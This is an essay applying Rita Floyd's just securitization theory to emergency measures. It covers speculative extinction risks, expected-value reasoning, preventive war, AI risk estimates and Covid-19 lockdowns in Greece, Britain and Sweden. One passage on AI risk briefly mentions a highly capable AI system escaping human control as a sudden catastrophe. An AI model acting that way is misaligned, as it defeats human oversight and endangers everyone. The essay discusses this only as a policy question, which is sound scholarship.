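| **Drought disaster:** Millville, a city of 500,000, is running out of water | Repairing leaks, bringing in water from elsewhere | Soldiers at water sources, taps off for most of the week | Reservoirs keep falling too fast |

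A government has to try the measures it would normally use for such a problem, but it does not have to invent new ones. Nor does it have to try them one after another, and it usually tries several at once. Floyd calls the right length for this trial the "sufficient-time gap", which is long enough for the measures to fail but short enough not to endanger people unnecessarily.

In Gabenia, officials can see within days or weeks whether the nets and the repellent are working, because hospitals count new infections. In the climate case, finding out whether a policy works could take 18 months or more. Researchers have to collect data from many countries, and a recession or a spell of warm weather can reduce emissions for a while without any change in policy. Measures against terrorism are harder to judge than either, because nobody knows how many people are planning attacks that the police have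 not discovered.

Floyd argues that the trial should not be shorter for deadlier threats. If its length depended on the number of people at risk, the 500,000 people of Millville would have to wait longer for rescue than the larger population threatened by climate change, which seems wrong to her. In her view, all threats that pass the proportionality test have equal standing. The exception is when a government has the resources to deal with only one of two threats, in which case it should usually deal with the more harmful one.

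But proportionality compares the good and harm that securitization would do overall. It does not measure the harm from waiting another month, which can differ greatly between two threats that both meet the proportionality requirement. Floyd has a reason to take this into account, because she already requires that a trial should not endanger people unnecessarily.

### Who decides that ordinary measures have failed

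A government and its critics may disagree about whether the trial has gone on long enough. Floyd proposes that the government ask what a reasonable person would conclude, an idea she takes from the common law. In practice, officials would publish the evidence and reasons on both sides, then judge which side is stronger. They could also keep records of past threats, including what they tried and for how long, and use them as precedents.

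Baciu (2024), in a review of *The Duty to Secure*, asks from whose perspective a securitization counts as just, since different audiences understand security differently. The reasonable-person test does not remove this problem, because the government still weighs the reasons. Publishing those reasons does, however, give critics something specific to dispute.

Public demand alone does not make emergency action a duty. In *States and the Obligation to Securitize*, Floyd imagines that 70 percent of Millville's residents call for emergency measures before the city has finished trying ordinary ones. She says they have a right to protection, but no right to a particular method of protection until must cause applies. Similarly, she says a rich state that has poisoned a poor one's water by dumping waste there has to deal with the problem, but may try less harmful solutions first.

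Once must cause applies, a just state's duty to its own people is overriding. It may conscript police, soldiers or doctors if too few volunteer, and it must ask for help if it has no functioning army. The duty to foreigners is weaker and lapses if the rescuing state lacks willing personnel or if the rescue would make its own people seriously insecure. A danger to all humanity falls under both duties, because every state has citizens at risk. Floyd's *The Duty to Secure* makes the UN Security Council responsible when nobody else will act, including for unintended threats.

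The rules of conduct are just as strict when emergency action is a duty. Floyd says torture may be easier to excuse when securitization was a last resort, but it remains wrong. If emergency measures are proportionate and have the best available chance of success, a government can have a duty to use them even when that chance is slim.

### Measures that can fail only once

In each of Floyd's six cases, people survive the failure of an ordinary measure and can try something else. If mosquito nets do not stop the dengue outbreak, some people die, but Gabenia can then send in the army. If an ordinary measure against human extinction fails completely, nobody is left to act. A catastrophe that permanently ruined humanity's prospects would leave survivors, but they could no longer prevent it. Read literally, the rule would therefore impose the duty only when emergency action was too late to prevent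 the catastrophe.

A measure can fail before the disaster happens, which narrows the problem. Gabenia's ordinary measures fail when infections do not decline, long before the disease has killed everyone. Floyd counts foiled terrorist attacks as well as successful ones, and in Millville the warning is the level of the reservoirs. An existential danger that builds up visibly can satisfy must cause in the same way, if the warning comes early enough for emergency measures to work.

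Some dangers may give no such warning. Suppose one engineered virus could kill nearly everyone, and governments rely on the companies that make DNA to check their customers. After twenty years, nobody has made the virus. If the checks have a 1 percent chance of failing each year, the probability of twenty years without a failure is about 82 percent (0.99^20). If the chance is 5 percent, the probability is still about 36 percent. Twenty years without a failure is only a little more than twice as likely at the lower failure rate as at the higher one. Such a record is weak evidence that the checks are good enough, and it can never satisfy the requirement of must cause, because nothing has failed.

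Floyd does allow an exception. If ballistic missiles are on their way to a state, its government must use any missile defenses it has, because it is too late to try diplomacy. She explains that a government needs evidence about how well each option would work. It usually gets that evidence by trying an option, but if it already has the evidence, it does not need a trial. In a footnote she accepts that modeling may sometimes provide the evidence, and mentions vaccine research.

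For some existential threats, the duty to take emergency action can rest on the exception to the requirement that ordinary measures fail first. Suppose astronomers are sure that a large asteroid will hit the Earth in three years. A space agency working under normal budgets and laws would need seven years to build a spacecraft that could deflect it, while a government that took over factories could do it in two. Engineers can estimate building times from earlier missions, so there is good evidence that the ordinary program would be too late. As with the missiles, the government does not have to try the ordinary program first.

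For the engineered virus, the evidence would have to come from a different source, such as testers who order dangerous but incomplete sequences under false names and count how many companies send them. If most did, the checks would have failed without a catastrophe. Even then, governments would first have to consider making the checks compulsory and inspecting the companies, since ordinary law allows both. The exception would apply only if governments also had strong evidence that these improvements would not work or would come too late.

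High estimates of the probability of extinction may help to show that the danger is a just cause, but the missile exception also needs evidence about the alternatives. A model of the alternatives could provide some of that evidence if researchers had checked its predictions against similar events. Vaccine researchers can compare their models with clinical trials, but there are no past cases of human extinction to compare a model with. Researchers would instead need to be able to test its parts separately, such as its estimates of how fast a virus spreads or how often inspectors miss a hidden laboratory.

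Accepting any forecast in place of a trial would also create a duty whenever emergency measures look slightly better, which is the 51-to-49 case that Floyd wanted to avoid. Her rule suggests a limit. She leaves actors free to choose only among options that reach some threshold of working, and only if there is no "huge disparity" in how likely they are to work. She gives no figures and doesn't say what happens if the disparity is huge before anyone has tried anything, but the natural reading is that actors are no longer free to choose. On this reading, a government with good evidence that ordinary measures had a 5 percent chance of working and emergency measures a 60 percent chance would have a duty to securitize, provided the other conditions held.

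Floyd compares how likely the options are to work, so the size of the stakes cannot produce this disparity on its own. On her wording, 51 percent against 49 is a small difference even when everyone might die, and the government may choose either option. Someone counting lives would call the same difference huge, because with eight billion lives at risk, two percentage points is 160 million expected deaths.

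In 2019 she seemed to want a stronger duty for such cases. She wrote that some threats to humanity's existence, such as a highly contagious plague, oblige states to protect their citizens by all available means. She was arguing against the view that states never have a duty to securitize, and she did not say whether the duty would begin before they had tried anything else. Her point covered only threats from nature or from people who do not realize what they are causing, not deliberate attacks or foreseeable harm from negligence, which could be just as deadly.

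The missile exception is a better basis for the duty because it does not depend on where a threat comes from. In some cases, though, the evidence about ordinary measures is too weak to rule them out. A government may then securitize if it passes the tests for permission, but Floyd's rule does not oblige it to. Her reasonable-person test is least reassuring in these cases. She points out that officials who decide too early that they have a duty to securitize have at least done something permissible. But they cannot correct the mistake of deciding too late if the danger is extinction.

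## Whether an uncertain risk of extinction can justify emergency measures

A government can have a duty to use emergency measures only if it is permitted to use them, and permission depends partly on probability. Floyd requires a danger to threaten its referent object with "a sufficiently high probability", but she gives no figure when stating the test, and her invented cases don't supply one. In most of the invented cases in *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, the harm has already begun, and for the planned terrorist attacks she stipulates that the intelligence is reliable. Governments would have to act against extinction before it happened, and often on much weaker evidence.

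### Small probabilities and enormous losses

Many people who study existential risk calculate an expected value, multiplying the size of a loss by its probability, instead of using a probability threshold. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 percent risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million risk amounts to 8,000.

Comparing threats by expected deaths conflicts with Floyd's test, which requires a high probability of harm. The virus in the hypothetical quarantine had a 70 percent chance of escaping and 70,000 expected deaths, and it easily counted as a just reason for emergency measures. A 1 percent risk of extinction carries over a thousand times as many expected deaths, but it might not count at all, because few people would call 1 percent a high probability.

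Whether a measure is proportionate depends on how much of the risk it removes, which is usually not all of it. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, a measure that cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would save 8 million expected lives, enough to outweigh the harm from almost anything a government does in peacetime. A measure that completely removed a one-in-a-million risk would save 8,000 expected lives, so it would be disproportionate if it killed 10,000 people.

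Proportionality rules out very little if it counts future generations. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024), a critique of the field's dominant methods, cites a low estimate of 10^16 future people if humanity stays on Earth. On that estimate, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive. A measure that reduced the risk by one in a trillion would save 10,000 expected lives, so it would be proportionate even if it were certain to kill 9,000 people. Bostrom uses figures as high as 10^54 and concludes that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. He was arguing about where altruists should direct their efforts, but the same calculation would also justify emergency powers.

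Pascal's mugging is a philosophical thought experiment about this kind of reasoning. A stranger claims to be a wizard and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The claim is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. According to Cremer and Kemp, people who use expected values in this field usually reply that dangers such as advanced AI are probable enough to matter anyway. Even if that is true of AI, it leaves open what to do about dangers that are much less likely.

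The multiplication also applies to the dangers that a measure creates. Suppose worldwide surveillance lowered the probability of an engineered plague by one in a million but raised the probability of a permanent global dictatorship by two in a million. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes such a dictatorship, and if the two outcomes were equally bad, surveillance would do more expected harm than good. Nobody can estimate either change that precisely, so the verdict would depend on a guess.

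Cremer and Kemp give historical reasons for taking such side effects seriously. In the United States, the danger of nuclear war led to unprecedented secrecy and gave the president alone the power to launch nuclear weapons. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after controlling for the disaster's severity. This is only a correlation, and governments that are coping badly may use more emergency powers, but it counts against assuming that these powers at least save lives.

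### What a probability threshold blocks and what it costs

Floyd's theory avoids the problem of Pascal's mugger, in which a tiny probability multiplied by enormous stakes seems to justify action. A danger that is too improbable fails the theory's first test, just cause, so its size never enters the proportionality calculation, even for someone who believes in 10^54 future people. Cremer and Kemp recommend a similar threshold or plausibility check for research on existential risk, to keep attention away from highly improbable dangers.

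The drawback of a probability threshold is that it excludes dangers just below it, however many people they threaten. If the threshold were 5 percent, a 4.9 percent risk of extinction would permit no emergency measures, despite 392 million expected deaths. A 5.1 percent risk to an island state of 10,000 people might permit them, with only 510 expected deaths.

The threshold rules out only emergency measures for risks that fall below it, though. A government could still pay for telescopes, inspect laboratories and negotiate treaties, and it could use expected deaths to decide how much to spend on each. The threshold causes serious harm only when emergency measures could deal with a danger that ordinary politics cannot.

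A threshold also needs a time period. A risk of 0.1 percent a year is about 10 percent over a century but only about 1 percent over a decade, so a government that wanted emergency powers could get them by choosing a longer period. One sensible choice would be the time ordinary measures take to work. If countries could negotiate and enforce a treaty in ten years, the risk in the 2090s does not justify emergency measures now.

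Governments could also reach the threshold by combining risks. Ten independent risks of 1 percent each give a nearly 10 percent chance that at least one occurs. Floyd's rule that emergency measures should address only the threat that prompted them partly guards against this, because the probability of the other nine could not justify a measure against one.

Lowering the probability threshold as the stakes rise may seem more reasonable, but the threshold would still need a minimum below which no stakes were high enough to justify emergency measures. If it fell in exact proportion to the size of the loss, the test would be the same as multiplying the probability by the loss, and a large enough loss could justify emergency measures however unlikely it was, as in Pascal's mugging. Floyd's theory doesn't set this minimum, and no calculation can settle it, because the choice depends on how much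 wrongful coercion people would accept to avoid a small chance of disaster.

### People who are not yet born

The 10^16 future people count toward proportionality only if they are part of the referent object. Floyd does not mention future people in her criteria, but she justifies protecting human beings because they have intrinsic value and basic needs, and these reasons apply to some people who are not yet born.

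If a catastrophe happens in 2110, most of the people it kills will have been born after today. They will have the same needs as anyone else. Including them hardly changes the calculation, because the number of people alive at any one time is still in the billions.

The enormous figures come from counting people who would never exist if humanity died out. People who never exist have no unmet needs and no survival to endanger, so Floyd's theory seems to exclude them. Cremer and Kemp describe a similar view from the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births.

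Total utilitarians disagree. They want to maximize total well-being, regardless of who has it, so they consider a happy life that never begins as much of a loss as one that ends early. Floyd's definitions cannot refute this view. But a total utilitarian who wanted to use her theory would have to replace its account of what deserves protection, which is a much bigger change than adding more people to the total.

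Some philosophers think humanity is valuable in itself, which would be a reason to preserve it without counting every life that extinction would prevent. This view does not fit Floyd's theory well either, since she values states, ecosystems and species only for how they serve people's needs.

Her focus on needs could make a permanent collapse of civilization weigh more than extinction, though most people who worry about existential risk would consider extinction worse. After a collapse, the survivors' descendants would exist and go without things they needed, so they could count as part of the referent object for as long as the collapse lasted. Over thousands of years, they might outnumber everyone alive today.

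### Preventive war and the need for evidence

Just war theorists face a similar problem when a state wants to attack before its enemy does. McMahan's *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* distinguishes pre-emptive defense, against an imminent attack, from preventive defense, against one that may come later. Preventive war is illegal, and lawyers disagree even about pre-emption. The Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy nevertheless argued for acting early, even if the time and place of an attack were uncertain, because "the greater the threat, the greater the risk of inaction". Under this reasoning, the threshold for action falls as the stakes rise. The United States acted on it by invading Iraq in March 2003, and inspectors later found no stockpiles of the weapons it had cited.

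McMahan first considers the view that imminence matters only as evidence that harm is likely. An attack in progress makes harm very likely, and an imminent one makes it likely enough to justify force. The size of a speculative threat must be discounted by its probability, which makes it hard to show that war would be proportionate. On this view, other evidence that harm is likely could replace imminence.

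McMahan's example is a patient who will be completely paralyzed in a week and has an enemy who plans to kill him in the hospital. The patient has overheard the plan and read about it in the enemy's diary. The police do not believe him, no other hospital can keep him alive, and he cannot hire a bodyguard. McMahan thinks most people would accept that the patient may kill his enemy now. The example is convincing because the patient has strong evidence and no alternative. A speculative risk of extinction has much higher stakes, but there is often no comparably strong evidence for it.

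Real courts set the threshold higher. McMahan describes women who killed violent husbands in their sleep because they reasonably believed that the men would soon put their lives at grave risk. Courts have denied that this was self-defense, even when they accepted that the belief was reasonable. One reason is that people are supposed to go to the police, but this reason is weaker for a danger to all humanity because there is no world police force.

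McMahan also asks whether states would accept the same rule if others applied it to them. The Bush administration relied mainly on the claims that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, had recently waged aggressive war and habitually threatened the United States. Critics pointed out that similar claims were true of the United States. By the same test, a government that claims the right to sabotage foreign laboratories over a one-in-a-million risk of extinction has to accept that foreign governments may do the same to its laboratories.

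McMahan's deeper objection is that the people attacked may not yet have done anything to make them legitimate targets. He calls preventive war "necessarily indiscriminate" for this reason, in a passage quoted by the Mises Review, but concludes that it can be just in principle, though very rarely in practice. *Tanner Lecture Commentary* (McMahan 2007) describes an intermediate view, in which averting a future threat cannot justify starting a war but may be a legitimate aim in a war that has another just cause. The equivalent for securitization would be to let emergency measures justified by another threat also address an uncertain risk of extinction, but Floyd's rule against using an emergency to deal with a different issue leaves little room for this.

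Floyd's theory depends less on guilt than just war theory does. In *Solar Geoengineering*, Floyd (2023) counts it as an advantage that her tests also cover dangers nobody intends, such as climate change. This makes the theory much more useful for extinction risks, but it also removes a safeguard. McMahan can object that the targets have done nothing wrong, however probable the danger is. Floyd has to rely more on the probability being high and on the rights her conduct rules protect.

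### Rataj on intentions and capabilities

Probabilities are especially hard to judge when they depend on someone's intentions. In *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, a master's thesis supervised by Roe, Rataj (2022) argues that Floyd underestimates this difficulty. To establish that an intended threat is real, Floyd compares the adversary's words with its actions to judge its intentions, and examines capabilities such as weapons, military budget and available soldiers.

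Rataj finds neither reliable. Frightened states buy weapons just as aggressive ones do, and most weapons can be used for attack or defense. Two states that both want peace can therefore alarm each other into an arms race or even a war, a problem scholars call the security dilemma. Researchers have since tried to work out whether this happened in the Yugoslav wars, but they used information that nobody had at the time.

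It is unclear how much capability an actor needs to pose an existential threat. Floyd writes that al-Qaeda remains an existential threat to individuals in the West as long as it can recruit jihadists. Rataj rightly asks how many recruits that takes, since even one could kill someone. A lone bomber may be very likely to kill somebody while posing a tiny danger to any particular person, so the probability of harm depends on whether the referent object is "some people", each individual or the whole country.

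Floyd argues that leaders need decisive evidence, not certainty, to justify emergency measures. Rataj accepts this logic but rightly points out that it leaves open when the evidence is sufficient and who should judge. But if intentions are hard to read, the evidence will seldom be decisive, and Floyd's theory will permit emergency measures less often. That suits Floyd's aim of making securitization rarer, though it could be disastrous if a small group were secretly building a weapon that could kill everyone.

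Rataj goes too far when she claims that, without a way to assess intended threats, the theory could not be used to tell whether any threat is real. Her criticism applies to terrorists and hostile states, but much less to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, which involve no intentions, and only partly to accidents, where the main question is what a technology can do.

### What the estimates rest on

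Published estimates of extinction risk differ enormously, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 percent per century | Extinction from natural causes | Humanity's long survival |
| 1 in 6 over the next century (Toby Ord, philosopher) | Existential catastrophe from any cause | One scholar's judgment, using a survey for AI |
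| 1 in 2 by 2100 (Martin Rees, astronomer) | Collapse or extinction | One scientist's judgment |
| Over 10 percent within a decade (Evan Hubinger, AI researcher) | Human extinction | One insider's judgment |

The first three figures come from Cremer and Kemp, who complain that journalists keep reporting Ord's figure as the probability of extinction, although it is for existential catastrophe, which is a broader category.

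The natural risk is the easiest to check. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone each century, the probability of surviving that long would be about 2 in a billion (0.99^2000). At 0.05 percent per century it would be about 37 percent. (People can only ever look back on a history of survival, which weakens the inference somewhat.)

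Scientists can also estimate the risk from asteroids by studying craters and counting the asteroids in the sky. If an impact like the one that wiped out most dinosaurs happens roughly once every 66 million years, the chance per century is about 1 in 660,000. The historical record of disease gives little information about the risk of an engineered pandemic. Plagues have killed huge numbers of people, but none has come close to killing everyone, and they spread without air travel and without anyone redesigning the germs.

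A danger with a low base rate can still be a just cause. If astronomers calculated that a particular asteroid would hit the Earth, the probability of an impact would jump from almost nothing to near certainty. An outbreak of a new disease can have a similar effect. In both cases, a general risk becomes a specific threat at an identifiable moment.

There is no base rate for extinction caused by AI. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, notes that data on unprecedented risks can be scarce or unreliable, which limits any numerical estimate. One alternative is to survey machine-learning researchers, as in the study behind Ord's estimate for AI. These researchers know how AI systems work, but that does not make them good at predicting the systems' effects on civilization, and they have no earlier cases to test their forecasts against. Cremer and Kemp doubt that the survey Ord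 used can determine whether AI is an existential risk.

Hubinger leads alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, at the AI company Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety reported his estimate in its newsletter *AISN #81* in September 2026. He is well placed to know about the technology, but others can check his estimate only by examining the reasons behind it. He also judged current models to be low-risk, so his estimate is mostly about systems that do not exist yet.

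Floyd's test in effect requires both a high enough probability and good enough evidence for it. Suppose astronomers had tracked an asteroid well enough to know that it had a 10 percent chance of hitting the Earth. The evidence would be excellent, so the only question would be whether 10 percent was high enough. For a 10 percent risk from AI, the figure is in dispute. If half of a group of experts thought the risk was 20 percent and the other half thought it was 0.1 percent, the average would be about 10 percent, even though none of them believed that figure. A government could not treat that average as decisive evidence. It would have to examine why the experts disagreed and whether tests of actual systems supported either side.

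### Sudden and accumulating AI catastrophes

Most people who discuss existential risk from AI assume a sudden disaster, such as a highly capable system escaping human control. Kasirzadeh calls this a decisive risk and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. For instance, false content might erode public trust while cyberattacks damage infrastructure and automation puts people out of work. The final shock could be fairly modest, and a healthier society might have survived it.

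A sudden catastrophe could come without warning, but any warning would probably concern a particular system or project, and a government could ask how likely that system or project is to cause a disaster. An accumulating catastrophe has no single system or project to assess. Suppose twenty disruptions gradually raise the probability of permanent collapse from 1 percent to 10 percent, and 10 percent is the threshold for just cause. The twentieth disruption then creates a just cause even though it is no worse than the third.

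There is nothing wrong with that in principle, since a bridge can fail under the twentieth truck even when all the trucks weigh the same. But engineers can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear, and nobody can calculate how much disruption a society will withstand. Kasirzadeh suggests using historical precedent, expert consensus and continual monitoring to set critical thresholds for AI's social risks, but leaves evaluating them to others. Without a reliable measure, officials could not tell how close a society was to collapse, and people might identify the crucial disruption only afterward.

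Wolfendale's argument about white supremacy, in the symposium on Floyd's book, offers a partial solution. She describes harms that together amount to an existential threat, even if no single event does. By the same reasoning, a society could have just cause for emergency measures against AI once the combined damage left people unable to meet their basic needs. But Wolfendale describes harm that people already suffer and can document. Her argument does not establish how probable a future collapse must be to justify action before the damage is that severe.

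Emergency measures could also make the problem worse. Kasirzadeh's list of AI's social risks includes mass surveillance and the loss of trust in ruling institutions, so a government that responded with secret monitoring would add to the accumulating risks. The response might also start as gradually as the danger. Rataj discusses Jef Huysmans, a security scholar who argues that securitization often grows out of routine practices such as cameras, algorithms and data collection, without a dramatic declaration. If so, there might never be a point when anyone had to show that the threat was real. Ordinary laws on fraud, privacy or cybersecurity avoid this problem because a legislature can pass them after a few disruptions without proving that anyone's survival depends on them.

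## Covid-19 lockdowns

In spring 2020, governments around the world closed schools and shops and ordered people to stay at home. Most of these lockdowns meet Floyd's definition of securitization, because most people would ordinarily find such orders unacceptable and many leaders justified them by declaring a threat to survival. Covid-19 was never likely to wipe out humanity; in the first wave, it killed around 1 percent of the people it infected in rich countries, and most of those who died were old. But a danger can be a just cause without threatening everyone, and the pandemic provides far more evidence about both the danger and the response than any forecast of extinction can.

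The World Health Organization had counted just over 7 million Covid-19 deaths by September 2024, according to *COVID-19 and the Limits of Critical Security Theory* (Holland and Jarvis, 2024). The true toll is higher, because many people died without being tested. The organization estimates 14.9 million excess deaths, or deaths above the number normally expected, for 2020 and 2021 alone.

### The Greek study

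Georgia Dimari and Nikos Papadakis applied Floyd's tests to Greece in a 2022 study. They asked whether the government had started the emergency justly and whether it had carried it out justly.

Greece confirmed its first case on February 26, 2020, in a young woman who had just returned from Italy. The government canceled all festivals the next day, as Papadimos (2020) recounts in *COVID-19 in Greece*. It closed schools and universities on March 10 and restaurants, museums and shopping malls on March 13, a day after the first reported death. From March 23, people could leave home only for approved reasons, such as buying food or exercising, and they needed a signed form or had to text the authorities. These restrictions lasted 42 days, according to *Impact of COVID-19 Pandemic on Mental Health and Socioeconomic Aspects in Greece*. When the government began relaxing them on May 4, Greece had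 recorded 146 deaths in a population of 10.7 million. Britain had recorded more than 28,000 by then, about 30 times as many per head.

Dimari and Papadakis examined 85 statements and legal documents dated from February 26 to June 15, 2020. They used findings from the natural sciences to establish that the threat was real, and analyzed what politicians and scientists said and what the legal texts allowed. Greece met the standard in both parts of the analysis.

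| Floyd's test | Finding for Greece |
|---|---|
| Just reason | The virus was an existential threat |
| Right intention | The actors who declared the emergency were sincere |
| Proportionality in starting | Protecting survival and public health outweighed the suspension of liberties |
| Proportionality in carrying out | The response suited the threat |
| Necessity | The measures did not cause more insecurity than they were meant to remove |
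| Discrimination | The government respected the rights of the people it was protecting |

The finding on sincerity is plausible, but public statements are weak evidence for it, since an insincere government would make the same ones. The Greek minister of state told the *New York Times* that his colleagues preferred "a significant financial sacrifice" to losing lives. The government's decision to shut much of the economy is more convincing, because almost nobody had died yet and Greece was only just emerging from a ten-year economic crisis.

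The choice of legal powers also supports the verdict. *Legal Aspects of Measures Implemented for the Management of SARS-Cov-2 Crisis* (Kyrgos, Karageorgou et al., 2023) compares three routes the government could have taken. A "state of siege" would have let parliament suspend parts of the constitution, but it requires war, military mobilization or an attempt to overthrow democracy. "Emergency civil planning" would have put the armed forces in charge, in a country where people still remember the military dictatorship of 1967 to 1974. The government instead used emergency decrees, which lapse unless parliament ratifies them within 40 days. Kyrgos and colleagues cite the finding that the measures were proportionate, but they think the question needs more research.

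The study's verdict on rights is too generous, or at least too general. In *Greece's Covid-19 Response*, Tsourdi and Vavoula call the response effective but criticize two measures. One required people to tell the state by text message why they were leaving home, which some lawyers argued violated the core of the constitutional right to personal freedom. The other kept asylum seekers in crowded reception camps under special movement restrictions long after the authorities had let everyone else out.

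Asylum seekers matter to the verdict because the discrimination test exists chiefly to protect people whom the authorities treat as dangerous. A government can respect the rights of the citizens it is protecting and still fail the test. When the virus arrived, Greece was already treating migration across the Turkish border as an emergency. Dimari's earlier article, *The Emergence of a New Security Apparatus in Greece* (2021), argues that the response to Covid-19 gave new impetus to treating migrants and refugees as a security threat. If so, at least some of the measures addressed an issue other than the virus, which Floyd's rule of proportionality in conduct forbids, though that would not make the whole lockdown unjust.

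The study also covers the months when lockdown is easiest to defend. *Different COVID-19 outcomes among systemic rheumatic diseases* reports that Greece had recorded 6,504 deaths by the end of February 2021. About 98 percent of them came after the first lockdown began to ease. A second lockdown started in November 2020 and lasted until after March 2021 in Athens. Sotiropoulos, Huliaras and Karadag (2021), in *Greece Report*, judge that the government enforced it less successfully than the first, and note that Greece never tested its population on a large scale. Testing does less harm than confinement, and tests were scarce everywhere in March, so the lack of testing is harder to excuse in November than in March.

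### What governments knew in March 2020

Floyd judges leaders by the evidence available to them, so a fair test of the first lockdowns has to start with the forecasts of the time. On March 16, 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody did anything to slow the virus. Isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping people over 70 away from others would reduce deaths to about 250,000 but still leave hospitals overwhelmed. The team concluded that only restrictions on the whole population could keep hospitals from being overwhelmed. Ministers could also see what was happening to hospitals in northern Italy.

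On those figures, a British lockdown had a just reason and a better chance of success than the milder package. Whether it was proportionate is less clear. The Imperial team explicitly left economic and ethical consequences out of its report, and the government had no comparable estimate of the harm from closing schools or postponing medical treatment. The expected saving of perhaps 200,000 lives was so large that a lockdown of several weeks would have been proportionate on almost any estimate of its harms. The case for a year of lockdown was much weaker, yet the model assumed that the country would need strict measures for about two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived, which the team thought could take 18 months or more.

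Floyd suggests that the pandemic may show securitization to be "sometimes morally permissible, if not required". In Britain's case, it is easier to show that the lockdown was permissible than that it was required. The government advised people to avoid pubs, offices and unnecessary contact on March 16, and Boris Johnson, then prime minister, announced the lockdown on March 23. A change in behavior takes around two weeks to show up in hospital admissions, so ministers could not yet have known from experience that the advice had failed. If they had a duty to lock down, it was because of the exception for cases where good evidence shows that trying milder measures first would take too long. Italy's experience and the model's forecasts came close to meeting that standard.

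The duty can also apply to governments that refuse to act. In a 2021 talk, Floyd cited Jair Bolsonaro, then president of Brazil, as an example of failure because he declined to treat Covid-19 as an emergency. Protesters in Brazil called for more securitization, while protesters elsewhere opposed it.

### Whether there was time to think

Ian Loader objects that emergencies leave no time for moral tests. Floyd replies by citing the fortnight between the first stay-at-home advice on March 12 and the legal lockdown on March 26. She is right that this was long enough for officials to compare options, but a delay of that length could also do great damage. By late March, government scientists thought the epidemic was doubling every three or four days. At that rate, unchecked infections grow about sixteenfold in two weeks.

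Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic published its findings on these decisions in November 2025. It cited modeling suggesting that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 2020, nearly half the first-wave total. It also found that earlier and milder restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. Both findings depend on models, but the basic reasoning is sound, because delay makes every later option worse when an epidemic is growing exponentially.

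Floyd's example shows that moral reflection was possible, but it also supports part of Loader's case. If a government starts to ask about proportionality when infections are already doubling twice a week, each day of discussion leads to more deaths. Much of the discussion could have happened earlier. Britain confirmed its first cases on January 31, more than seven weeks before the lockdown, and the inquiry called February a "lost month". Officials could have used that month to estimate the harms of closing schools and work out how to support people in isolation. A government can do most of this work even before a particular virus exists.

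Floyd proposes that researchers observe how officials make such decisions to learn whether they usually have time for ethical questions. She also raises the possibility of making moral principles into laws that courts enforce. Writing rules in advance would save some time, but a court could not review a lockdown thoroughly in the few days before it had to begin.

### Sweden and the less harmful alternative

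Sweden is the closest thing to a test of whether ordinary measures could have worked as well. Its government mostly relied on advising people to work from home if possible, keep their distance and stay in if they felt ill. It also used some compulsion, banning gatherings of more than 50 people in late March 2020 and visits to care homes soon afterwards. Older students studied from home, but schools for children under 16 stayed open, as did shops and restaurants, and nobody needed permission to go outside.

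*The Swedish Covid-19 strategy and voluntary compliance* is about whether the strategy was a failed securitization or a way of managing security that followed from Sweden's constitution. There are good reasons to favor the second answer. Swedish law gives the government no general power to declare a state of emergency in peacetime, and expert agencies have considerable independence from ministers. In Floyd's terms, Sweden mostly tried politicization.

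The results depend on which countries one compares. By the end of June 2020, Sweden had recorded about five times as many deaths per head as Denmark and about ten times as many as Norway or Finland, all of which had imposed stricter rules, but somewhat fewer than Britain. Its Nordic neighbours are the better comparison because they resemble Sweden more closely in wealth, housing and health care. But the virus had spread more widely in Stockholm before anyone noticed, so the rules do not explain the whole difference.

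Over 2020 to 2022 as a whole, Sweden's excess mortality was among the lowest in Europe on several estimates, and much closer to its neighbors' than it had been early in the pandemic. Sweden's official Corona Commission concluded in 2022 that relying mainly on voluntary measures had been fundamentally right. It also said the government should have done more, and sooner, in February and March 2020. It had earlier criticized the failure to protect care home residents.

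Sweden therefore shows that a rich country with high trust in its institutions could get through the pandemic without a general lockdown, but not that Britain could have done the same from March 23, when it had more infections than it knew about and its hospitals were filling up. Floyd's test compares the options open to a particular government on a particular day, and a policy that would have worked three weeks earlier is no longer one of them. The earlier delay still counts against the government, because it had a duty to try ordinary measures in time.

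### How many lives lockdowns saved

Estimates of how many deaths the first lockdowns prevented differ by a factor of hundreds. Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial estimated in 2020 that government measures had prevented about 470,000 deaths in the United Kingdom by early May. Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke, three economists who reviewed the published research, estimated that the spring lockdowns prevented about 1,700 deaths in England and Wales.

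The two figures rest on different comparisons. Flaxman's team compared what happened with an imaginary Britain in which the virus spread unchecked and nobody changed their behavior. Frightened people stay at home even without an order, so this comparison credits the law with some of what they would have done anyway. Herby and his colleagues tried to isolate the effect of stricter rules compared with looser ones. That is closer to what Floyd's theory requires, since the alternative to a lockdown was never to do nothing. But their result depends heavily on which studies they included and how much weight they gave each one, and other scientists have criticized both choices. An average across many places and policies also can't establish what a lockdown achieved in one country at one moment.

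The harm from lockdowns is hard to measure for a similar reason. The British economy shrank by about 10 percent in 2020, but much of that would have happened without a lockdown. Adam Sheridan and colleagues, economists at the University of Copenhagen, used bank records to compare spending in Denmark, which closed much of its economy in March 2020, with spending in Sweden, which did not. Spending fell by 29 percent in Denmark and 25 percent in Sweden. Most of the economic damage in those first weeks seems to have come from the virus and people's fear of it, with the law accounting for only about four percentage points of Denmark's fall in spending.

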